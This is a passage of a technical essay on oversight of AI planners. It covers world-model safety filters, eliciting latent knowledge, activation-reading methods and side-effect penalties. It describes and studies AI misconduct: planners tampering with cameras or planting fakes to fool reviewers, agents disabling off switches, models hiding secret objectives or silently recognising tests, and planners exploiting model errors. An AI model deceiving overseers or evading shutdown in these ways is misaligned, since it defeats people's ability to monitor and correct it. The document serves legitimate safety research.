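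UNISafe sets its warning threshold by conformal calibration. The maze and rice experiments calibrated on recorded harms to limit missed harms, but UNISafe has no examples of the unfamiliar failures it should catch, so it uses ordinary held-out trajectories to limit false warnings. For each of 30 Jenga trajectories, Seo and colleagues found the disagreement level that 90 percent of the steps stayed below. They used the 28th smallest of these levels as the threshold ε. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 90 percent chance of staying within the threshold for at least 90 percent of its steps. The guarantee doesn't cover what share of unfamiliar situations, or of harms, will exceed the threshold.

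UNISafe then treats unfamiliar futures as failures. Let ℓ(z) be a learned score that is negative for known failures, such as a fallen block. The combined margin is

m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

with κ a positive constant, so m is negative if there is a known failure or if disagreement exceeds the threshold. The filter also has to look ahead, because a tower that is already tipping may be impossible to save. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, it learns a value

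V = min{m, max V′}

where V′ is the value after the next action and the maximum is over possible actions. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If a proposed action leads to a low value, the filter substitutes a fallback action. If the disagreement is above the threshold even for the fallback, the robot halts, and Seo and colleagues recommend that it ask for human help.

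A review system could copy this by offering a more familiar plan when there is one, and otherwise telling the reviewer that no reliable preview is available.

### Blocks and Jenga

In another version of the driving task, the warnings helped most when the training data had few examples of failure. Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 trajectories that avoided an obstacle with a varying number of random ones, some of which hit it. With 50 random trajectories, UNISafe classified 5 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 30 percent for a filter without the ensemble. With 500, both filters had a balanced accuracy of 97 percent.

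In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The training data contained 3,000 trajectories, and each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
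| Ensemble that doesn't separate out chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures but replaced more than a third of the actions. The ensemble that didn't separate out chance had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

In the Jenga experiment, a real robot arm had to remove a block from a tower and place it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 trajectories without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 recorded failures, all of which had brought the tower down, and let a filter intervene. The failure rate was 8 percent with UNISafe and 82 percent with the filter that considered only known failures, even though that filter had a stricter threshold.

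Every replay was of a failure, so these figures don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a safe player. The tower was also arranged nearly as it was in training. Disagreement stayed below the threshold when the researchers changed the target block's color, but larger visual changes made the robot halt.

### Long previews

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement among the predictors can fade during a rollout while the error grows. They tested a common type of world model on four simulated movement tasks, with rollouts of 50 steps. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to its usual level, even as the predicted body positions drifted away from the true ones. The rollouts seemed to be drawn toward latent states that were common in training, where the predictors agree. The rollouts also overestimated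 reward.

A long preview may look more familiar and more successful than the real outcome. If any step sets off a warning, a builder should keep that warning on the screen for the rest of the preview, because an average over all steps could hide it. This wouldn't help with rollouts that began in familiar states, where disagreement stayed low even as errors accumulated. For those, a shorter preview with frequent new observations is safer.

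### Learning from recent errors

Disagreement can also miss an error from the start. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car moving at a constant speed, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement was no higher inside the region than outside, because every model in the ensemble had learned only from driving at the normal speed. When UNISafe was the filter, the score stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

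Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares predictions with what happens. After each action, the encoder infers the latent state zₜ with the help of the new observation, and the filter measures its distance from the predicted state ẑₜ:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

Recent errors set the radius q of a ball around the next predicted state. This ball is the uncertainty set, containing the latent states that seem possible given how wrong the model has recently been. The filter searches it for the state with the lowest safety value,

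V̄ = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ q

and switches to a fallback action if V̄ is too low. While the model predicts well, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which updates the calibration after every step. The filter sets the radius to the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors, with αₜ starting at 0.2 in the robot experiments. Each error inside the radius raises αₜ by 0.01, and each error outside lowers it by 0.04, which enlarges the radius. The adjustments balance when one error in five falls outside. Held-out trajectories provide an upper limit for the radius, and the filter starts at that limit because it has no recent errors yet.

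In one of Cao and Bansal's simulations, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. In the example they show, their adaptive filter intervened in time, while a filter without adaptation intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. They also decoded the worst state in the uncertainty set into an image, which showed that the vase might topple. A preview could show such an image next to the expected outcome, so that the reviewer sees how badly the plan could go if the model stays as inaccurate as it has been.

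Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot whose task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. They ran each filter on replays of 20 failures and 20 successes in each of three conditions, 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many failures, but the other two prevented few. In the third condition, camera images reached the world model ten frames (two thirds of a second) late, and the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. Delayed images still look normal, which may be why UNISafe responded too weakly.

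Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius, but it is loose. For a 100-step run with the tomato task's settings, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 62 percent of the steps, and it holds only with a probability of at least 75 percent. The limit also applies to prediction errors rather than harms.

This method can measure an error only after the robot acts, so it suits robots that replan often. The preview of a first plan can benefit only from the cautious starting radius, and an irreversible action may be over before any error appears.

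### Unfamiliar situations and missing variables

Both methods monitor quantities that the world model represents. Suppose the mopping robot has already cleaned hundreds of wooden floors. All its predictors predict a dry surface after the five-liter plan, so disagreement is close to zero. When the robot mops, water gets under the boards, but the surface dries and the encoder infers almost exactly the latent state that the model predicted. Neither method warns the reviewer about the water under the boards.

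If the training data came from tile, the predictors may disagree about how fast the robot's first wooden floor will dry, and the reviewer gets a warning. The warning may save the floor, but partly by luck, because it concerns how fast the surface dries and doesn't mention the boards.

The usual response to such a warning is to collect more data. Hansen and Wang did this for ten new tasks, using one of their signals to choose what to record. With 50 trajectories per task, the average planning score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, close to the 0.36 they achieved with expert data. They conclude that these errors are fundamentally a problem of data coverage. That conclusion fits errors in what a model predicts, but not variables that no sensor records. Recordings on wood would make the mopping robot's warning disappear, but the model would still have no variable for water under the boards.

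Some hidden variables do leave traces in the recordings. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) describe a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may deliver the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the camera doesn't show. If the recordings contain both outcomes, the model can learn to predict a range of outcomes without a variable for oil. UNISafe's score would largely ignore this range, because the predictors model it as random variation. Seo and Bajcsy's method plans for the worst outcome in a calibrated set of plausible ones. On a real robot arm, their safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

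A preview of that worst case could show the flipped egg. It might also show bulging boards if some floors had bulged while the robot was recording. Boards that swell weeks later don't affect the predicted range.

| Situation | Do the predictors disagree? | Do later observations contradict the model? | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wooden floor after training on tile | Probably | Possibly | Disagreement, before the robot acts |
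| Car on a slippery region | No | Yes | Recent errors, once the car is on it |
| Unknown amount of oil under the egg | Not much; all predict a range | No; either outcome is within the range | Worst outcome in the range |
| Seepage under a familiar type of floor | No | No | None |

### False warnings and what calibration promises

Many unfamiliar situations are harmless. In the driving task, the area outside the picture was safe but missing from the training data. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, so that the filter would not penalize successful escapes. A builder can make such exceptions only for situations already known to be safe.

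False warnings can also keep a robot from finishing its task. In the vase simulation, Cao and Bansal altered the model's time step or delayed its observations. UNISafe then had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar, and the robot repeatedly retreated until it stalled. The researchers point out that an unfinished task does less harm than an irreversible failure, since the robot can still continue.

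False warnings also use up a human reviewer's attention. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans would cause harm, and the system flags half of these and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewer gets 59 warnings, of which only 10 are justified. A reviewer who finds that about five out of six warnings are false may start dismissing them without looking. Naming the unfamiliar object, or marking it in the video, would at least make each warning quicker to check.

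A narrower warning may be easier to tune. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user specify a failure with an image, then use conformal calibration to set how closely the robot's latent state may resemble it. The user can make the filter more or less cautious about that failure without retraining it. But a picture of swollen boards wouldn't help the mopping robot if its rollouts never come close to such a state.

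Conformal guarantees hold only for new cases that resemble the held-out ones. A threshold calibrated on tile may give too many false warnings on wood, or fail to warn the reviewer when a warning is needed.

The guarantee can also fail in a familiar house. Mootz and colleagues require the builder to finalize the encoder and the scoring method before using the calibration cases. A builder who adjusts the score until those cases look good needs a new set. The filter can also change which situations the robot encounters. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's recovery movements may be missing from the calibration data. A human reviewer could cause the same problem if their rejections lead the planner to propose new kinds of plans.

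## Asking the model about harms it knows of but does not show

The world model accurately predicts the puddle behind the refrigerator, but the video doesn't show it and no reliability warning will reveal it. A reviewer could learn about the puddle by asking the model, if the answer comes from the latent state rather than the video. Training a model to give such answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make powerful AI safe.

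### The SmartVault

Their example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI does it. A predictor uses the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a good rating.

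Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people must judge them by the footage alone. A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets the same rating as one in which a thief takes it and either leaves a convincing fake or tampers with the camera. Christiano and colleagues think installing more sensors is sensible but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might get around any set of sensors, and the owner would be adding them as protection from the same system that guards the diamond.

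If the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will leave a fake, its calculations must represent the fake somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter honestly answers no, the reviewer can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

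### Direct translator and human simulator

Training a reporter requires questions with known answers. The builder could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. The reporter learns from people's labels of these easy episodes, and the builder hopes that it will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can understand.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at every point in space, whereas a person thinks in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag." The reporter they want is a direct translator, which looks up where the predictor places the diamond and converts the position into the person's terms. Training may instead produce a human simulator,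 which works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. With z′ for the predicted latent state, D(z′) for the preview, u for the plan and q for the question, the two are

direct translator: answer = T(z′, q)

human simulator: answer = B(D(z′), u, q)

In the easy episodes, people draw the right conclusion from the video, so T and B give the same answers and fit the labels equally well. If the labelers occasionally make mistakes, B fits better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

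The human simulator's answers depend on the latent state only through the preview, so they give a reviewer who knows the plan and has watched the preview no information about what it leaves out. They may even mislead the reviewer, because "the floor is dry" sounds like independent confirmation of a preview that shows a dry floor.

### A proposed fix and its counterexample

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method.

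In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, then labels the episode. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the footage is genuine. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, while a direct translator gives the right one if the predictor has represented the attack.

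The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter notices weakness 9 and matches the operator's label. It is wrong only when the predictor has also missed the attack, and the direct translator would be wrong then too, so the labels still don't favor the direct translator. The two reporters differ later, when the planner finds an attack based on physics that people don't know, such as an unfamiliar way to corrupt a memory chip. The direct translator would report the tampering, which the simulated observer would miss.

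Other fixes penalize reporters that are complicated or slow, and each has its own counterexample. A builder could also easily compare a reporter's answers for two nearly identical episodes that both involve tampering, where the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions only the visible tampering is probably simulating a person. The breaker answers that a reporter could learn to give consistent answers across such episodes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could satisfy it by using the latent state as a random seed to choose among the explanations that fit the footage.

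These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues chose a worst-case standard because they want a method that still works for AI far more capable than people. The builder of a mopping robot has an easier problem. A cheap camera behind the refrigerator can supply correct labels for things the reviewer can't see, and a human simulator would get many of those labels wrong.

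### When the model doesn't know either

In this game, a wrong answer counts against a method only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. The last condition most likely holds when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but the reporter answers that the event did not happen. In the SmartVault example, the predicted footage is correct because the predictor accounts for the fake diamond.

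The puddle behind the refrigerator meets this test because the latent state contains it, so a reporter that describes the floor there as dry has failed. The seepage under the boards does not, because the world model doesn't represent it, and so neither a preview nor even a perfect solution to ELK could reveal it.

An honest reporter's answer about the seepage depends on the model's defect. If the model has no variable for water under the floor, the reporter would say that the model has no information about it. If the model has the variable but the wrong dynamics, the reporter would say that the boards will stay dry, which is false, and the reviewer cannot distinguish this answer from a true one. A reporter that can answer only yes or no has to pick one even when the model has no information, so a builder should allow "unknown" as an answer and include examples of it in training.

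A reporter built on a large language model might still output a warning that water can get between old floorboards. The warning could save the floor, but it would come from the language model's general knowledge. The reviewer could get the same warning by describing the plan to an ordinary chatbot.

### The debate over what reviewers can ask

*Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022), a short post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, makes a similar point about much more powerful systems. Its analogy is the Hawaii chaff flower, which went extinct because people built things nearby without thinking about it. An AI could likewise wipe out humanity as a side effect of some enormous project without ever considering the harm. Someone who inspected its reasoning would find nothing alarming, and would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated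 plan without the AI's help.

Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that an AI is much less likely to gain a huge amount of power this way. People would be trying to notice and prevent it, so an AI that got past them would probably have been reasoning about how to avoid being noticed. Shlegeris also suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of its proposed action. An AI could probably answer this correctly before it was powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

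Wentworth doubted that organizations would ask, or that the answer would be informative if they did. A language model may produce whatever text usually follows such a question, without using its predictions about the plan. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, pointed out that ELK is meant to solve this problem, and Wentworth agreed that people would use a good solution.

Wentworth mainly objected that reviewers don't know what to ask. If they ask whether people will be happy with the outcome, the answer can be yes despite effects that people would never notice but would object to if they did. Asking the AI which questions matter doesn't solve this, because reviewers can't check the reply without knowing what is important.

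Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, mostly agreed with Shlegeris. He argued that while people can still switch an AI off, it has to avoid easy plans that would expose it as misaligned, such as openly asking for more resources. To avoid them, the AI must either reason about what people will notice or have habits that training selected because people would notice such plans, and overseers have some chance of catching either one during training. Shah was more sympathetic to Wentworth's claim about an AI running on computers that nobody supervises.

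Shlegeris and Shah have a good argument that a successful plan to take power has to deal with people's resistance. It doesn't apply to the kitchen, because nobody resists seepage until the boards swell, so the planner can cause it without modeling people at all. Wentworth's point about questions holds even without powerful AI, since a reviewer who has never heard of seepage won't ask about it.

In the comments, William_S suggested rewarding an AI for writing critiques that convince people they would be unhappy with a plan's outcome. The reviewer would then not have to work out what to ask. William_S noted that the AI might also learn to write convincing critiques of good plans, so the method would need a further check, such as a debate between AIs.

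In a comment, leogao separates three cases that the discussion had treated as one. The table illustrates them with examples from the vault and the kitchen.

| Case | Example | What an honest reporter would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intended | The AI disables a camera so that nobody can stop it | The disabled camera |
| Harm known but ignored | A puddle spreads behind the refrigerator | The puddle |
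| Harm not foreseen | Water seeps under the boards | Nothing about the boards |

In leogao's view, the case of a known but ignored harm is equivalent to ELK, and solving ELK doesn't help with unforeseen harms. These range from harms the AI could have predicted with more care to harms no amount of care would have revealed.

The same comment points out that honest answers have a side effect. An AI that expects people to reject any plan with a disclosed harm has an incentive to find plans whose harm it can't foresee, or to stop people from interfering. An ordinary planner that doesn't anticipate rejection also becomes more likely to choose a plan with an unmodeled harm when plans with disclosed harms are removed. In the earlier search over 100 plans, ten plans have unmodeled harms and score one standard deviation better on average. Suppose we add ten plans that score equally well but cause harms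 that the model predicts and the preview leaves out. Without a reporter, the top plan is harmful 72 percent of the time, and half of those harms are unmodeled. If an honest reporter exposes the ten added plans and the builder removes them, the chance that the top plan is harmful falls to 53 percent. But the chance of an unmodeled harm rises from 36 to 53 percent, because all the remaining harms are unmodeled.

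### Experiments with language models

Most recent experiments on elicitation use language models, because researchers can give a model a secret and then check whether a method recovers it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides three families of secret-keeping models and shows that elicitation methods help auditors uncover what the models conceal.

Some methods train the model to be more forthcoming. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a confidential second objective. In one task, it had to organize a day trip and also share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. When asked afterward about hidden goals, the fine-tuned model reported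 whether it had one almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98). The original model always denied having one and scored 0. Follow-up questions recovered 28 to 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

The hidden objectives were written in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat text it had been given. Questions about whether its behavior could cause harm worked less well, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't obviously harmful. A reviewer of plan previews mostly needs answers about harm, and about side effects that nobody wrote down.

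Other methods read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, which serve roughly as a latent state. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer any question about another model's activations. Such an oracle is much like the SmartVault reporter and has a similar weakness. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. A good score therefore doesn't show that the oracle has found anything the text leaves out.

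An oracle can also miss information that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a reviewer shouldn't treat an oracle's failure to mention a harm as evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Both kinds of reporter need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method that doesn't. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of

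‖h − ĥ‖²

so the text has to contain enough information to recover h. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

This partly answers Wentworth's objection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The verbalizer's descriptions showed that the model had begun to treat the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, and before any plausible clue in the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They say it is hard to imagine which question would have led them to these examples.

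The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, they read descriptions of 50 randomly chosen positions and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts counted was above 5 percent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The share was 4 percent in ordinary coding sessions. No one can check these figures against what the model represented, but the share rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being tested.

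The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about a Korean dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable, and so are claims that recur at neighboring positions. If the method worked equally well on the mopping robot's latent states, a reviewer could take repeated mentions of standing water seriously but would have to check where the water was.

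In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested more directly whether such descriptions reveal knowledge that a model doesn't give when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language. The model answered once from the text and once from descriptions of its activations as it read that text. The answers based on descriptions were more accurate for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so there was less hidden knowledge to elicit.

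Longer training didn't always make the descriptions more useful. Scores for the historical period rose and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training gradually replaces details that help reconstruction little with details that help it more. This could remove a small puddle from a description, much as an encoder can drop it from a latent state.

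In another of their tests, a judge used the descriptions to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor richer input to the verbalizer improved the results. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. This limitation matters less for plan previews, because a reviewer who wonders whether half a liter of water would be safer can run the world model on that plan.

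If the builder already knows which harm to look for, a simpler tool such as a linear probe may be better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which text descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies the SmartVault's problem of distinguishing a good outcome from one that only looks good in the measurements. It suggests combining several of the best detectors if avoiding tampering is especially important. It also suggests comparing predictors of increasing power, since some predictions may shift abruptly once a predictor is capable enough to detect the tampering.

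### Reporters for world models that plan

All these experiments with activations used language models. Two robotics projects come closer to a reporter for a planner, although both were meant to improve the choice of plans rather than uncover hidden harms.

In *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a robot's policy proposes several plans, such as different ways to pick up a mug, and a world model predicts the latent states that would follow from each. The researchers keep the world model fixed and feed these latent states, through one added layer, into a vision-language model in place of the image data it normally receives. The vision-language model is fine-tuned to describe the robot's behavior, and then chooses the plan that best fits the request, so that a robot serving water to a guest doesn't put its gripper inside the cup.

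On real robots, the method improved on the original policy by more than 30 percent. It also did about 40 percent better than vision-language models that had to predict outcomes themselves. Wu and colleagues found that the vision-language model could pick up fine details from the latent states that it couldn't see in decoded images. This is good evidence that a reporter can use information that a preview conveys poorly. But the training descriptions were about the robot's behavior, such as where it grips the mug, so the reporter may never mention a spill elsewhere in the room even if the latent state contains it.

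Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, do without predicted images. Their model takes the current camera image S, a sequence of actions a and a question about the future, and returns an answer. To plan, a person or another model turns the task into questions Qᵢ with desired answers Aᵢ and weights wᵢ. The planner then looks for the actions that maximize

V(a) = Σ wᵢ p(Aᵢ | S, a, Qᵢ)

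where p is the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. For example, the planner can prefer actions that make "yes" a likely answer to "Is the gripper touching the block?" In simulated tasks with blocks on a table, refining an existing policy's actions this way raised the success rate from 14.4 to 81.6 percent. In a second set of tasks, it rose from 45.3 to 76.0 percent.

The training answers came from the simulator's record of where every object was. This avoids the main cause of human simulation, because the answers don't depend on what a person could see. Real kitchens have no such record, and Berg and colleagues suggest having vision-language models write the answers from images. In their tests, 87 to 92 percent of these answers were correct. But a vase that has fallen behind the sofa isn't in the image, so answers written from images could teach the model to answer according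 to appearances.

The main experiments used a fixed list of questions for each task, so Wentworth's objection applies here too. The planner can also exploit errors in the model's answers, as in the failed searches that Tian and colleagues studied. If asked whether such a plan will work, the model would probably answer yes, in line with its own mistaken prediction.

Neither project trained a reporter on visible harms and then tested it on harms that the preview leaves out. A builder could do this for the mopping robot by placing a second camera behind the refrigerator. The builder would first use a probe to confirm that the latent state represents puddles there, then train the reporter only on visible puddles and ask it about the hidden ones. A direct translator would report the hidden puddles, while a human simulator would describe a dry floor. To check whether the answers depend on the latent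 state at all, the builder could swap in the latent state from a different kitchen and keep the video and question the same. If the builder used moisture meters under the floorboards instead, the test would end at the first step because the probe would find no representation of that moisture in the latent state.

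## Penalizing side effects inside the planner

An impact penalty lowers the planner's score for plans that make unnecessary changes, so the reviewer should get a less disruptive plan. The penalty applies to change in general, so the builder doesn't have to list every fragile object. Reliability warnings and questions to the model give the reviewer more information about a plan, but only after the planner has chosen it.

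Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for a step as

r − β d(s; b)

where r is the task reward, s is the state after the action, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They want the penalty to handle two cases differently. A robot crossing a room should go around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible change would prevent the omelette too. A suitable β outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

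### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline is the robot's starting state, which is the obvious choice, the planner also penalizes changes the robot didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test games, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The eaten sushi counts as a deviation from the starting state, so agents with this baseline learned to take the dish off the belt.

The baseline could instead be the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. In a second game, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in this baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

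A revised version of the paper adopts a baseline that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. The baseline is the state that would follow if the robot did nothing instead of its latest action, so each effect counts only once. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt, the method runs the model forward from both the actual state and the baseline state with the robot idle, then compares the results. This baseline can also excuse harmful side effects. A self-driving car that did nothing on a winding road would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats incurs no penalty when compared with that outcome.

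### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the robot can still bring about. The reachability of state x from state s is

R(s; x) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from s to x, the maximum is over the robot's possible policies, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever getting to x. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set S:

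d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max{R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0}

The sum runs over every state x. States that become easier to reach don't offset the losses.

The key experiment used a game in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. The agent can push it back from there but ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting position after either route. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the baseline state was still reachable, was therefore at its maximum for both routes, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route because that route makes more states unreachable. On a scale where the unsafe route scores 0 and the safe one scores 1, agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close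 to 1, and agents with no penalty scored 0.

The researchers tuned β separately for each penalty and game, using a performance measure that included the side effect. The result shows that a good β exists, but it doesn't show that a builder could find it without knowing the harm. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) consider starting with a penalty weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warn that the next step down might skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behavior.

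### A room with a vase

A small calculation shows how the penalty depends on the model. Suppose a robot can stand in any of nine cells of a room, and a vase in the room is either intact or broken. This gives 9 × 2 = 18 states. A broken vase can't be repaired, and γ is 1.

If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all 18 states, since it can always break the vase later. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the nine states in which the vase is broken. Reachability falls from 1 to 0 for the other nine states, so the penalty is 9/18 = 0.5. If the detour around the vase reduces the reward by two points, the robot takes the detour for any β above 4.

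The result changes if the model has either of the two defects that lead to unmodeled side effects.

| World model | States | Reachable after doing nothing | Reachable after the collision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 18 | 18 | 9 | 0.5 |
| No variable for the vase | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Has the vase, but predicts that it never breaks | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

In the last two rows, no value of β helps, because β multiplies zero. The planner takes the shortcut, and the preview shows a robot crossing a room without doing harm.

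Even with an accurate model, the penalty doesn't reflect how much people care about a change. With a second vase there are 36 states, and the penalty rises from 0.5 for breaking one vase to 0.75 for breaking both. But any permanent yes-or-no change halves the reachable states. If the model had a variable for a pencil mark on the wall that nobody can erase, the penalty for making it would also be 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback, although someone would then have to judge which states matter.

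### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for a goal that someone might later want the agent to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most future reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

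SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward and λ plays the role of β. The penalty compares how well the agent could pursue each goal after acting with how well it could do so after waiting. Turner and colleagues named the method attainable utility preservation (AUP).

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so an agent incurs a large penalty for disabling its off switch. An agent that expects people to shut it down can pursue almost any goal better with the switch disabled, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain.

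Their main experiment compared several agents in five small grid games. Each agent had to complete a task without causing a particular side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling the off switch. The agent's reward did not account for the side effect. An AUP agent that planned ahead achieved the best outcome in all five games, while a standard agent failed three. A relative reachability agent failed two, but it counted only losses and used the older baseline, in which the agent never acts. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with their design choices.

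Each auxiliary reward function assigned a random number to every possible state. In a version that learned without a model, five of these functions were enough. They can work because a crate stuck in a corner makes every state with the crate elsewhere unreachable, and some of those states have high random rewards.

In the vase example, suppose an auxiliary reward function gives each of the 18 states a random value between 0 and 1, and the robot can go to the best state it can reach and stay there. The best value averages 0.947 when the robot can reach all 18 states, and 0.9 when it can reach only the nine that remain after the vase breaks. With many such functions, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 5 percent of SCALE. If the only auxiliary goal is to keep the vase intact, the penalty is 100 percent. In the model without a vase, the robot has nine states before and after the collision,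 and no function of those states can depend on the vase, so the penalty is zero however many auxiliary goals the builder adds.

All these experiments avoided that problem because the agents could observe everything relevant in the game. The planning agents also had perfect models. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that a real agent has to compute both the baseline and the deviation with its own imperfect world model. They found little research on what happens to impact penalties as that model changes.

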